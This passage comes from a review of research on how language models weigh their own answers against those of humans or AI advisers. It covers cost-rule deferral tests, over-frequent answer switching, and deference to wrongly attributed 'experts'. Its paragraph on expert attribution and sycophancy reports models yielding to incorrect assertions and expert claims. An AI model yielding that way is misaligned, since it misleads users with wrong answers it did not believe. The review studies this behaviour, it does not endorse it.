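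After a success in the three-job scenario, the prompt lists four probabilities, one for each combination of good or weak at X and Y, but the model still has to add two of them to get 72.5%, convert that into a chance of success, multiply by the loss and compare the result with the backup's fee. A model that had been updating its estimate wrongly may now choose correctly, but one that already chose well can make a new mistake in the remaining steps. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since each model ran each scenario only once per condition.

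All the partners were simulated, and the models were told how likely a partner was to be good at a job (70%, for example). They wouldn't have that number for a real colleague, so a high score shows that a model can plan with known probabilities, but not that it can judge how reliable a person is.

### Weighing the model's answer against another's

The two studies show that some language models can follow a cost rule when the prompt supplies the numbers. Learning to defer depends on comparing the model's own chance of being right on a case with a real human's, and neither study tests that comparison. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study, only the model can err. Chu and Huang let the partner err, but the model's own skill at the jobs never matters.

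*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, comes closer to that comparison, but with an AI adviser in place of the human. Models picked a city's latitude from two options, then were told that another language model, with a stated accuracy, had picked the other one. A model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's answer is still 63% likely to be right.

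Gemma 3 12B switched its answer more readily as the adviser's stated accuracy rose, but it switched much too often. When the second prompt hid its first answer, it switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 77% for an adviser no better than a coin toss, 92% for one who was right 60% of the time, and 96% for one who was right 70% of the time. These are older models, and the advisers were fictional.

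Calling the adviser a human expert can also make models defer more. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions along with answers attributed to experts. These answers were right only half the time. When nine experts agreed on a wrong answer to a reading question, the models gave that answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when the same answer was attributed to other language models. But the prompts didn't mention the experts' poor record, and nine agreeing experts would normally deserve some trust. Telling a model to be more sceptical may not help much, since *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that gave in less to wrong assertions also tended to accept fewer correct ones.

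Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, varied a human's accuracy directly. They showed models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes. One was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet $100 on one of them. In mid-2024, most of the eight models favoured the algorithm, often even when the human was more accurate. According to the study's regression, the smaller models bet on a more accurate human about 31% of the time on a typical task. In January 2026, newer small models did so about 93% of the time, and the remaining preference for algorithms was borderline.

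This is good evidence that newer models can use a human's track record when the difference in reliability is large. Real deferral decisions often depend on much smaller differences, which ten past answers are too few to reveal. In addition, the models in this study chose between two other parties, so their own accuracy played no role.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) uses a prompt that states a model's chance of answering correctly alone, its chance after using a search tool, and a discount for the delay. If the chances are 70% and 80% and the delay reduces the reward by a tenth, searching is worth 0.9 × 80% = 72%, slightly better than answering at once. A developer could write the same prompt about a human, but would first need to estimate that person's accuracy on each kind of case, which requires the same records of human errors as training a rejector.
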